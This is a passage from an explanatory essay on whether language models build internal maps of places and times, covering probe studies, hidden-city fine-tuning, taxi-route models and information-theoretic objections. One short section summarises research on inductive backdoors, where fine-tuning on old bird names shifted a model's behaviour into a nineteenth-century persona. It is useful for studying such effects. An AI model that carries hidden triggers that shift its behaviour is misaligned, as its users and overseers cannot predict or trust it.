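| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.21, 0.13 | 1,192 km |
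| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.36, 0.24 | 758 km |

Identifying which Paris is meant improves the score a great deal. The article vectors match Pythia on R² and come within about 0.11 of Llama-2. On year of death, they reach 0.80 and Llama-2 reaches 0.82, which is not a significant difference.

The median errors differ much more. Half of Llama-2's predictions fall within 760 km of the true place, roughly the distance from London to Zurich. The article vectors have a median error of 2,450 km, about the distance from London to Moscow. Pythia's median error is half that of the article vectors, though its R² is about the same. R² depends on squared errors, so Pythia probably places most names more accurately but makes some very large mistakes.

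Barenholtz calls the article vectors an existence proof that fixed word associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once we know which place a name refers to. He doesn't present them as a fair competitor to a language model, because they start from the correct article, which the model has to work out from the name, and they come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the list of places. The table also leaves out the roughly 11% of places that have no article vector, and these are harder. Llama-2's R² on them was only about 0.70.

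He also tested how much of Llama-2's information about location is also in the word vectors. For each place, he removed the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from its word vector. This part made up a third or less of the variation in the activations, but removing it lowered the R² for latitude from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions made almost no difference.

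Some of the words behind the signal are easy to interpret. Places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while places further west are closer to the American universities "ucla" and "purdue". "Mozambican" and "dengue" are associated with the south. Others make less sense. The words most associated with the north include "xerox" and "caterpillar", and Barenholtz doesn't explain why. None of these words has a correlation with latitude or longitude above 0.45, but a probe can combine hundreds of such weak correlations.

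### Order within a country

Someone with a map of France can tell that Lille is north of Lyon, which they couldn't tell from knowing only that both cities are French. To test whether a model's predictions contain this kind of detail, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true positions and from the predictions, then correlated what was left. If the predictions reflected only which country each city is in, the correlation would be zero.

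Across all the test places that have GloVe vectors, Llama-2 scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude within countries. Squaring these scores shows that its predictions account for about 12% and 5% of the variation within countries. For historical figures, no model scored above 0.12 within centuries. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for that place's true country raised its R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93. Barenholtz concluded that most of the language models' advantage over word vectors comes from sorting places into the right countries and people into the right centuries, which richer word associations would also improve.

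The low correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a blurred map would produce them too. Suppose a model had a continuous timeline, and each prediction were the true year plus a random error of the same typical size everywhere. The expected correlation within groups is then roughly

r = √[ s ÷ (s + e) ]

where s is the share of the total variation that lies within groups and e is the share that the probe leaves unexplained. For year of death, s is 0.004 and e is 0.22, which gives 0.13. Llama-2's actual figure was 0.12. Its weak order within centuries is therefore about what we would expect from a timeline with errors that large, and it doesn't show that the model sorts people by century.

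For places, the same calculation gives 0.50 for latitude and 0.45 for longitude, well above Llama-2's 0.35 and 0.23, so its predictions seem to depend on countries more than an evenly blurred map would. The rise in R² after averaging by country is less informative, because averaging loses the 4% of the variation that lies within countries but also cancels many of the individual errors, which account for 12%.

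But Barenholtz's most interesting result suggests that the activations encode more than which country a place is in. He removed from them everything that a linear formula could predict from the country's name, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. The new probe could no longer predict where in the world a place was (R² was 0.01 or less), but it ordered places within countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe's weights had probably fitted the large differences between countries at the expense of the small ones within them. When Barenholtz also removed what the word vectors could explain beyond the country, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39.

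Llama-2 therefore encodes more about positions inside countries than the first probe could recover, and much of this information is not available from averaged word vectors. But the model may only be encoding which state or province a place belongs to. About a quarter of Gurnee and Tegmark's places had a state or province in their names, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and a probe could learn to place Iowa north of Florida even if the model encoded them only as two separate labels.

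### Leaving out a continent

Barenholtz made the held-out test harder by removing one continent at a time, and every model failed. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than giving every place the average position. With the Americas left out, its median error in longitude was 152°, where 180° would be the opposite side of the globe. He also divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and left out one period at a time. Llama-2's R² was then 0.19 and Pythia's was 0.11, while all the static word vectors scored below zero. The language models dated people from an unfamiliar period slightly better than the word vectors did, but still poorly.

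A missing country usually has neighbours in the training data, but a missing continent has few or none, so the probe has to extrapolate. This would be easy if the model had a single direction that rose steadily with longitude all over the world. The probe's failure suggests that there is no such direction, at least in a model of this size.

The model may still have a map. If maps in models are built from waves, as Karkada and colleagues argue, they are curved sheets, and a probe adds up waves to approximate a straight line across the places used to fit it. Beyond those places, the sum can be far from that line. A probe fitted without the Americas could therefore misplace Chicago badly even if the model had a good map of both hemispheres. The continent test is strong evidence against a flat map with fixed axes but much weaker evidence against a curved one.

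### Cities in the Atlantic

When Gurnee and Tegmark's paper came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but rejected the conclusion. "Correlations aren't causal, semantic models", he wrote. He pointed to the paper's world map, in which the probe had put dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean, a mistake he thought no sensible person would make. He also noted that earlier researchers had recovered geography from text with much simpler methods, and argued that nobody needs a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin often appear in sentences about Texas.

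The cities in the ocean may be due more to the probe than to the model. When a name is ambiguous, a probe that minimises squared error predicts a point between the possible places. "Boston" is a city in Massachusetts and a town in Lincolnshire, England, and if the activations are partly consistent with both, the longitude with the lowest expected error is in the Atlantic. The model's text needn't contain any such error. Marcus was right that the general finding was old, but he also doubted that large models did any better than the older methods. In Barenholtz's comparison, Llama-2 did do better, with a median error about a quarter of the roughly 3,000 km for averaged word vectors.

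Marcus had consulted Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and his co-author on an earlier book, who suggested a more useful test. It would involve asking the model how far a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic is from a city that the probe places correctly. Davis would have bet at very long odds that the model's answer would not depend on the probe's positions, and he took this as a sign that the model wasn't using its supposed map. A correct answer would fit his view, but it would also fit a model with an accurate position for the city that the probe had failed to recover. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the position in the activations and see whether the model's answer changed.

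Davis also objected that the map treats longitude as a number from −180 to 180, with nothing to show that the two ends meet. Fiji has islands on both sides of the 180° meridian, so a perfect probe would have to give neighbouring islands values almost 360 apart. This is a fair criticism of the probe, but the gap comes from the targets Gurnee and Tegmark chose. A probe for three-dimensional coordinates, like the one in the LessWrong post about a globe, avoids it.

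Some evidence suggests that models fail to use the geography they have learned. Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama-2 for the direction from one city to another. In seven of the fourteen questions, the cities' states, countries or continents suggested the wrong answer. Toronto, for example, is slightly south of Portland, Oregon, although most of Canada is north of the United States. GPT-4 got 33% of its answers right on these questions and 86% on the other seven. For Portland and Toronto, it gave the correct coordinates but still got the direction wrong.

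People make the same mistake. In a 1978 experiment that Fulman and colleagues describe, Stevens and Coupe asked people in San Diego to draw the direction to Reno, Nevada. Most drew it to the north-east, although Reno is to the north-west, apparently because they reasoned that Nevada is east of California. Human memory for places seems to be organised by region as well, yet few people would conclude that San Diegans have no mental map of the western United States. The experiment with models was also small, and several of its questions were close calls. For example, Toronto is only 4° off due east of Portland, and the models nearly always answered east. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

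A model could also give correct directions without storing any coordinates. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave eleven models prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked how Alice and Carol were related. They then spliced together activations from different prompts to find out how the models had stored the relationships. The models mostly stored each stated relationship separately and combined them only when a question required it, rather than working out one overall layout in advance. The same was true of orderings, such as who is older than whom. These relationships came from the prompt rather than the corpus, and none concerned geography, so the experiment shows only that models could answer questions about cities this way.

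Marcus thinks the models contain associations between words, some of which happen to match the world. Nearly all of the same findings also fit the view that the models contain a coarse map, with one point per country in roughly the right place, and Llama-2's activations contain some order inside countries too. Barenholtz himself says that the models may have something more than associations, and that his comparisons can't fully separate the two possibilities.

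Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture lies in between. They suspect that a model stores a position as a mixture of reference points at several scales, and that larger models have more points. If the activations for a Spanish town were a mixture of mostly Madrid and a little Barcelona, they would place the town somewhere between the two. With enough overlapping regions, knowing which ones a place belongs to gives its position. The disagreement is then about how fine the regions are and whether the model uses them to work out distances and directions.

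### Tests that could separate the readings

Barenholtz proposes testing models on places whose described location differs from what their names and neighbours suggest, such as a town with a Russian name that the text places in Idaho. He also suggests leaving whole groups out when fitting the probe, as he did with continents and periods. His largest model was the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, from 2023. He allows that much larger models may go beyond coarse sorting, so these tests would need to include them.

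An intervention within a single country would be a more direct test. Researchers could find the direction that still tracks latitude after everything that indicates the country is removed, then shift the activations for Marseille north along it. If the model uses a map, it should give a shorter distance to Paris while still placing Marseille in France. If it represents only countries, its answer shouldn't change. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tried this with places.

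A stricter test would leave whole regions out of the model's own training, not just out of the probe's. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* comes closest. The researchers trained three open models on descriptions of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, each paired with the listing's coordinates, but withheld listings from some areas. They then gave the models coordinates in those areas and scored the descriptions the models wrote by their similarity to the real ones. With coordinates written as ordinary text, the models scored 0.53 to 0.54 in Los Angeles, while copying the descriptions of the four nearest training listings scored 0.52. A numerical encoding of the coordinates raised the models' scores to between 0.54 and 0.55.

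The models had therefore learned slightly more than which listings were close by. But before this extra training, two of the three did worse than a description picked at random, even for locations that were not withheld. They learned about the missing areas from the listings and coordinates the researchers supplied, so the experiment doesn't test a map that a model has built from ordinary text.

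## Can a model infer a fact that no document states?

Llama-2 may not have needed to infer where Paris is, because Wikipedia often gives coordinates and people's birth and death dates, and many other websites copy them. A model trained on text that often puts "48.9° N" near "Paris" can store the number. Nobody outside Meta can count how often such facts appear in Llama-2's training text, because the company hasn't published it.

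The possibility that a corpus states a fact outright is more of a problem for single facts than for the layout as a whole. Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 world places have 79,170 latitudes and longitudes, and a corpus could easily state every one. The same places form about 783 million pairs, and no corpus gives the distance for more than a tiny share of them, but a model that had stored all the coordinates could calculate any distance. Stated coordinates alone don't explain why neighbouring towns should have similar activations, since a model could store "50.6" for Lille and "50.8" for Brussels as unrelated strings of digits. However, Heinzerling and Inui found directions in the activations that track the numbers a model is about to give, so stored coordinates could also produce a readable map.

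Some of the evidence from word counts avoids this problem. Tolkien's novels give no latitudes for Middle-earth, and Karkada and colleagues recovered the calendar after deleting the months' co-occurrences with one another. But neither result involves a large language model. To test one, researchers need a fact they know is missing from its training text. They can give something familiar a new name or write the whole corpus themselves.

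### City 50337

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, continuing its training on a small set of new texts that each gave either a distance or a compass direction. According to one, City 50337 was about 11,800 km from Santiago, and according to another, it was north of Kinshasa. None of the texts stated that City 50337 was Paris or that it was in France.

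If only its distance from Santiago is known, a hidden city could be anywhere on a circle around Santiago. A distance from a second city usually narrows this to two points, and a third distance leaves one. The team made the task harder by adding a random error of up to 200 km either way, converting about half of the distances to miles and rounding them to the nearest hundred. They compared each hidden city with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't guess the answer from its neighbours. Asking for the distance and the direction in five wordings produced 5,000 examples per hidden city. Comparisons among the hidden cities added another 45 per city, for a total of 25,225 examples across all five. The team ran the whole procedure ten times with different labels and wordings.

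Together, the examples can locate the city far more precisely than any one of them can. The error in a single distance is typically about 120 km, but errors average out. With 500 independent distances from all directions, an ideal calculation could place the city to within about 10 km.

When Treutlein and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. The baseline was how often the models gave the same name for the other labels, so a model that always answered "Paris" would not have beaten it. The models also identified the countries better than the baseline. In a harder question, they had to choose a common food for the city from five dishes, four of them from nearby countries. For Paris, for example, they had to choose boeuf bourguignon over dishes such as beef Wellington. They gave the correct dish an average probability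 of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. No training example mentioned food, so the models had to combine the city's identity with what they had already learned about its country.

The models' estimates of the distance from a hidden city to a new city more than 2,000 km away were off by 283 km on average. Errors were larger for closer cities, perhaps because fine-tuning included no short distances. A model could therefore identify City 50337 as Paris and still misjudge its distance from Brussels.

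The team also tried putting the examples in the prompt instead of training on them. GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline, whether the prompt had 10 examples about the hidden city or 200. GPT-4o, a newer model, did better but still fell short of fine-tuning. This suggests that the fine-tuned models learned the city's identity during training, rather than working it out from remembered examples when asked. But the models weren't allowed to write out their reasoning, and doing so would probably have helped them use the examples in the prompt.

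GPT-3.5 had already learned roughly how far Paris is from other cities. To predict the distances for City 50337, it only had to treat the label as another name for Paris. The instructions also helped by stating that a GPS company had given each city an ID and that the assistant had access to the real names. So the model inferred which city the label stood for, but it may have learned where cities are from stated coordinates.

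GPT-3.5 also favoured famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, it answered Istanbul, even when the team supplied distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. A program that calculated a position from the distances would not favour Istanbul, so the model was probably choosing among cities it had learned a lot about.

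The other tasks gave mixed results. In one, the models were trained on single flips of a biased coin and had to learn how often it landed heads. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from an 80% coin with 90% confidence, so no single text could reveal the answer. The models were often wrong, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin. In 22 of 24 cases, the team could tell from these probabilities which coin GPT-3.5 had been trained on.

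In another task, the models learned simple functions such as x + 14 from pairs of inputs and outputs, and could often write the formula. They had more trouble with complicated functions, and beat the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one function to the result of another. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, and reduced the distance error to about 180 km. Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless considered the ability unreliable. Both models are now several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

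### Bird names and chatbots

A model can make a similar inference about what historical period it is in. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

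A single old bird name is weak evidence of a date, but many together point to a period. As with City 50337, the model fitted new examples to something it had already learned, here an association between certain words and the nineteenth century. Betley and colleagues offer an explanation for this, but point out that explaining a result afterwards is different from predicting how a model will generalise from a new set of examples.

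Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model could connect a clue in its prompt with a fact from its training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the models sample answers in one chatbot's style and asked the models which chatbot they were. GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin, but both models mostly failed to name the others. The models were better at describing a chatbot's behaviour than at recalling its name.

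### A lookup table or a layout

A model trained from scratch has no previously learned map to rely on. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained such models on networks of points, using text that listed only which points were neighbours. Suppose an underground line has five stations, A to E, and the corpus states only that A is next to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. No document states that A is closer to C than to E.

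A model could store these four facts as a lookup table. Each station gets a random vector that serves only as a label, and the weights record which labels go together. The model can then retrieve B's neighbours, but the table has no entry for the distance from A to C or from A to E. To compare those distances, the model would have to look up A's neighbour, then that station's neighbour, and so on.

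Alternatively, the model could give each station a position. The four facts are enough to find these positions. We make a table with a row and a column for each station. We put each station's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 where the row and column belong to neighbouring stations, and 0 everywhere else.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
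| C | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue above zero is (0.951, 0.588, 0, −0.588, −0.951). For example, row B gives −0.951 + 2 × 0.588 − 0 = 0.225, which is 0.382 times B's own number, and every other row also gives 0.382 times its own station's number. The numbers fall steadily from A to E, so they put the stations in the right order. The same kind of slow wave orders the years in word vectors.

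Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested for such a layout with networks in which many separate paths lead out from one central point. The largest had about 50,000 points, and the paths were up to ten steps long. The models learned every pair of neighbouring points. For three-quarters of the paths, they also learned to name the first point on the way from the centre to the path's far end. They were then tested on the remaining paths, for which they had seen only pairs of neighbours. The best models were right up to 100% of the time.

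A lookup table makes this very hard to learn, because the model has to trace the whole path backwards and training gives it no feedback on the steps in between. The model failed when the researchers fixed the points' vectors at random values, which forced it to use a table. In the successful models, the first and last points of a path had similar vectors, so the model could pick the right path in one step. This similarity also appeared in models trained only on pairs of neighbours.

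The layout is surprising because training can find a lookup table more easily. On very small networks, training produced a table after two steps, while a layout took about 100. The researchers confirmed that the models had room for a table, and that a layout formed even without the usual penalties on large weights. They found a partial explanation in a much simpler model that scores each pair of points by multiplying their vectors. Its training favours the table's dominant patterns, which describe the network as a whole. They leave open whether the same happens in large models.

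The texts in this experiment were also unusually helpful. For large networks, the models needed to see each pair in both orders, since a model that learns "A is next to B" may not learn that B is next to A. A real corpus may describe a village as near a city far more often than the reverse.

### Cities without coordinates

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) applied the same idea to a real map. The corpus covered 5,075 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, each identified only by a code such as c_0865. It consisted of seven kinds of statement calculated from the cities' coordinates, such as the distance between two cities or whether the lines between two pairs of cities cross. The models never saw the coordinates, but a probe could recover them from most of the models' activations. When a model learned from all seven kinds of statement, a plain plot of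 the two main directions in its activations showed a recognisable world map.

Park wrote the corpus, so we know that no text in it stated where any city was. But it contained a huge number of precise geometrical facts, which is very different from what people write about cities.

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on statements about them. When the statements gave only distances, the model learned the distances but couldn't use the new cities for anything else. Statements about angles improved its results on every kind of question. Training on distances together with another kind of statement gave worse results than training on that other kind alone. When the fine-tuning included distances, probes fitted to the original cities misplaced the Atlantis cities by nearly ten times as much as when it didn't.

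GPT-3.5 had learned about City 50337, a label for Paris, mainly from distances and directions, yet it could answer questions about the city's food. The results may differ because GPT-3.5 could connect the label to its existing representation of Paris, while the cities of Atlantis had no counterpart in Park's model. That model was also much smaller and had far narrower training data, so the comparison is only suggestive. When Atlantis was in the corpus from the start, Park's model located its cities as accurately as any other group of cities.

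Models trained on the same statements can end up with maps of very different quality. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training texts. The models all predicted the text about equally well. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Depending on the model, between 7% and 50% of the test answers were within 10° of the true angle.

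A separate experiment showed that the map caused much of this. When Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to a model's activations during training, accuracy on the mixed test rose from 17% to 90%. Adding coordinates shuffled among the cities had no effect.

They also trained some models on a corpus that never related a city in the Americas to a city anywhere else. These models formed two separate maps, and the corpus gave little information about how they fit together. Later fine-tuning on the missing statements blurred the maps into each other without joining them, and accuracy on the mixed test was only 11%. They were able to join the maps by training the model to reproduce the activations of a second model whose corpus had mixed the two groups, which raised accuracy on the mixed test well above chance. Training it to copy the second model's text predictions had almost no effect.

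### Taxi routes

The best-known attempt to learn a map from sequences alone appeared to fail. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "NW". No route named the intersections along the way, and no text described the street network, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One corpus contained the shortest routes, another contained shortest routes calculated with slightly altered street lengths, and a third contained random walks.

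The models did very well on the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time. Linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argued that a model can predict legal moves without having learned much about the world. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full, a program that ignored the board and picked columns at random would choose a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are almost never full.

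Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether the models treated two different routes to the same place as equivalent. Two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination can make the same turns from then on. A perfect model would score 1. The model trained on random walks scored 0.50 and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

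Detours made the problem clearer. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model was much more robust, with 74% of its routes still valid when three-quarters of the turns were random.

A model with a good map might still make occasional mistakes in writing down its route. To rule out such mistakes as the explanation for the random-walk model's inaccurate map, Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the model's. They concluded that the models were far from having recovered the street map.

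Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disagreed after examining the activations of the random-walk model. They averaged the activations for each intersection and fitted a linear formula to predict its position from that average. For intersections left out of the fit, the formula predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988. Since no route contained a coordinate, the model must have inferred the layout from millions of lists of turns.

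Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the model used its record of the current intersection. When a taxi was one move from its destination, they changed the activations to indicate a different intersection, from which the destination lay in another direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would have been right from the new intersection. It never chose that move without the change, and it did so in 8% of cases when the change used a random intersection. This shows that the model uses its record of intersections, but they don't claim to have shown that it uses the latitudes and longitudes their formula could read.

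Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and the pattern for the current position becomes weaker when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. The model may then mistake the current intersection for another and choose a turn that is legal only at the other one. This happened more often in the test because training routes started 9 moves from their destination, while test routes started a median of 32 moves away. These mistakes are not random, which may be why Vafa and colleagues got a much better map when they used artificial errors. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct position after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

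This defence applies only to models trained on random walks. In the two models trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections, against 99.6% in the random-walk model. Predicting shortest routes requires little knowledge of what lies off them. Vafa and colleagues had found the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on artificially generated games passed their tests and one trained on championship games did badly. People don't write about places at random either, so the text used to train large language models is quite unlike the corpora that produced the most accurate maps.

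## Is the objection answered, or only moved to the corpus?

A critic can accept every result about hidden cities and taxi routes and still reply that the map was in the training data all along. The reply is easier to judge beside the original objection, which works for Othello because the moves fix the board:

board = f(moves)

Here f stands for the rules of the game, which are the same for everybody. A place name needs a second input,

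latitude = f("Paris", weights)

and training supplies it:

weights = T(corpus, seed)

T is the training procedure. The seed is a number that sets the computer's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training texts.

The name "Paris" doesn't determine a latitude by itself. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-3.5 could often identify "City 50337" as Paris, but only after fine-tuning changed its weights. So the original objection fails for places because its first premise, that the input text and fixed rules determine the world state, is false.

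The critic can repair the argument by moving it up one level, which gives the corpus version of the objection.

Premise 1: The corpus and the seed, together with the training procedure, determine the weights.

Premise 2: The weights and the prompt determine the activations.

A map in the activations is only a function of the training text, so it does not show that the model has any grasp of a world.

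Both premises are true, apart from small variations in how computers round numbers, but the conclusion leaves out the seed. Søgaard (2025) points out in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that theories which explain a model's grasp of meaning purely by its links to the outside, such as its training text, can't account for the influence of the random starting weights. Yang and Park's models, which differed only in their seeds, show how large that influence can be. The seed contains no information about where any city is, but it can affect how much of the corpus's geography a model retains.

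### The data-processing inequality

The critic also has a theorem to cite. Information theory measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which learning B reduces our uncertainty about A. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(world; weights) ≤ I(world; corpus)

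The weights can't contain more information about the world than the corpus did, however good the training procedure is, because training has no contact with the world except through the text.

Suppose a town is equally likely, as far as we know, to lie north or south of a river. The corpus has one sentence about it, by a writer who gets such things right 90% of the time. Reading the sentence reduces our uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so it contains 0.53 bits of information about the town's location. Now suppose that in 10% of training runs the weights record the opposite of what the sentence says. The weights are then right 82% of the time and contain only 0.32 bits. Better training could raise this to at most 0.53.

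The proof is short. We can count the information that the corpus and the weights together contain about the world in either order:

I(world; corpus) + I(world; weights | corpus) = I(world; weights) + I(world; corpus | weights)

The bar means "for someone who already has". The second term on the left is zero, because someone who has the whole corpus learns nothing more about the world from weights that depend only on the corpus and the seed. The last term can't be negative, so dropping it leaves the inequality.

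The limit applies to the corpus as a whole, and a single document may contain far less. If three writers report on the town and make their mistakes independently, their sentences together contain 0.86 bits. A model that combines the sentences can be more reliable than any one of the writers without violating the inequality.

The inequality also doesn't account for how easy the information is to use. A trillion words of web text contain the rough layout of American cities, but not in a form that anyone could read directly. Training may put that layout into a form that a weighted sum can recover. Pimentel and Cotterell's alternative measure was designed to capture this kind of gain.

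In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille (2026) give a practical example of information loss. They fitted linear probes to the activations for 100 French towns and tested them on 900 others. When they stored the models' weights at 4 bits per number instead of 16 to save memory, the probes always did worse. Models with about 70 billion parameters stored at 4 bits did no better than models with 7 or 14 billion stored at 16. A probe's error is not the same as mutual information, but the inequality implies that rounding the weights can't add information.

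For a modern chatbot, the corpus has to include more than the initial training text. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, stress that these systems also depend on tens of thousands of people who rate their answers. A rater who marks down an answer that puts Marseille on the Atlantic passes on information about France. The inequality holds only if we count such ratings as part of the evidence.

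### What "only a function of the corpus" can mean

The phrase combines three claims that need separate treatment:

- The model has no information about the world beyond its evidence.
- The facts that researchers recover from the model are facts about text, not about places.
- People worked out where things are, and the model copies the result.

The inequality proves the claim about evidence, but that claim holds for any learner. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out the position of an unseen planet, mainly from recorded positions of Uranus, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of where he predicted. His prediction was a function of those records and the laws of motion, yet he had a grasp of the world, so being a function of the evidence doesn't rule out such a grasp.

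A critic may answer that people have better evidence than a language model does, because they can look around, travel and check, which Bender and Koller's octopus could not. This is a serious point about the kind of evidence, but the inequality doesn't distinguish between kinds. The critic still needs to argue that no amount of text is enough.

### Are the recovered facts only about text?

Paris would be at 48.9° north even if nobody had ever written about it, but text is evidence of its position. Millière and Buckner describe the corpus as an indirect causal link between the world and the model, because people's dealings with the world shape what they write, and their writing shapes the model. If Paris were 500 km further south, its weather reports and railway timetables would be different, and so would the weights of a model trained on them.

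Models also learn facts that are only about text. In Gemma, the strongest pattern among the American states separated those with two-word names from the rest, which is unrelated to their location. We can find out which kind of fact a model has learned about places by looking at cases where the text and the world differ.

#### Where little is written

People write far more about some places than others. Decoupes and Guille cite an earlier estimate that only 18.7% of the documents in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, can be linked to a location. Urban, prosperous and English-speaking areas are heavily over-represented in it. A poor rural district has as much detail as Manhattan, but less of that detail appears in the corpus, and a model has no other source to make up the difference.

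Thin coverage mostly makes a map less precise, and needn't move places in any particular direction. When Decoupes and Guille asked 29 models directly for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous towns in mainland France, the best had an average error of 87 km. That is roughly the distance from Paris to Chartres, which is small enough for the map to remain recognisable as France.

Some of the errors matched neither the text nor the world. Several Mistral and Llama models had trouble producing negative longitudes, so they placed towns west of the Greenwich meridian the same distance east of it. This would move Brest, at the tip of Brittany, about 660 km east, to somewhere near Troyes in Champagne. It is very unlikely that many writers put Brest there. The models had probably learned the number and lost the minus sign, which is the kind of loss that the inequality allows.

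#### Where writers disagree

Borders are a harder case because communities write conflicting things about them. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) took 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list. They asked models which country each belonged to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it, for a total of 726 questions in 49 languages. To keep the wording constant, they translated one question template into each language and inserted the names.

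For 161 of the territories, Wikipedia lists a single country in control. GPT-4 chose that country 79.5% of the time in English and 76.9% in the controlling country's own language, but only 63.2% in the languages of the other claimants. It assigned Crimea to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian and to Russia when asked in Russian, though the Russian answer noted that most countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian.

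The language of the question doesn't change who holds the peninsula, so here the answers followed the text. The effect also depended on the instructions. When the researchers had GPT-4 begin its answers "As a UN peacekeeper", the gap between the controlling country's language and the others narrowed from about 14 percentage points to 7. When they had it answer as a citizen of the claimant country, the gap grew to 20.

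Extending this result to latitude would be a mistake. "Is Crimea a territory of Russia or Ukraine?" can be a question about control or about legal right, so different answers may both be defensible. Who owns a place also depends partly on what people declare and recognise, while its latitude doesn't. Russian and Ukrainian writers disagree about who owns Crimea but agree on its location. The study used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may be more consistent.

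#### Where the text stops

The clearest divergence comes from models trained only on text written before a certain date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of this text came from books in Harvard Library's collections. The cutoff falls just before the First World War, after which several European states disappeared and others replaced them.

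The team collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, up to 2025, and measured each model's surprisal on a description of the event and its year. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the text, divided by the text's length. It stayed about level across the centuries for the modern model Llama-3.1-8B, but for the historical models it rose around the cutoff and remained higher afterwards. The rise began slightly before the cutoff, perhaps because few books had yet mentioned the latest events.

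They also asked each model to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year. A strict score required the right year and correct information beyond what the question gave. A relaxed score required only the correct information. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned version of each model, and for TypewriterLM, the better of its two under the strict score.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before cutoff, strict (relaxed) | Events after cutoff, strict (relaxed) |
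|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% (0.5%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% (1.2%) | 0.0% (0.1%) |
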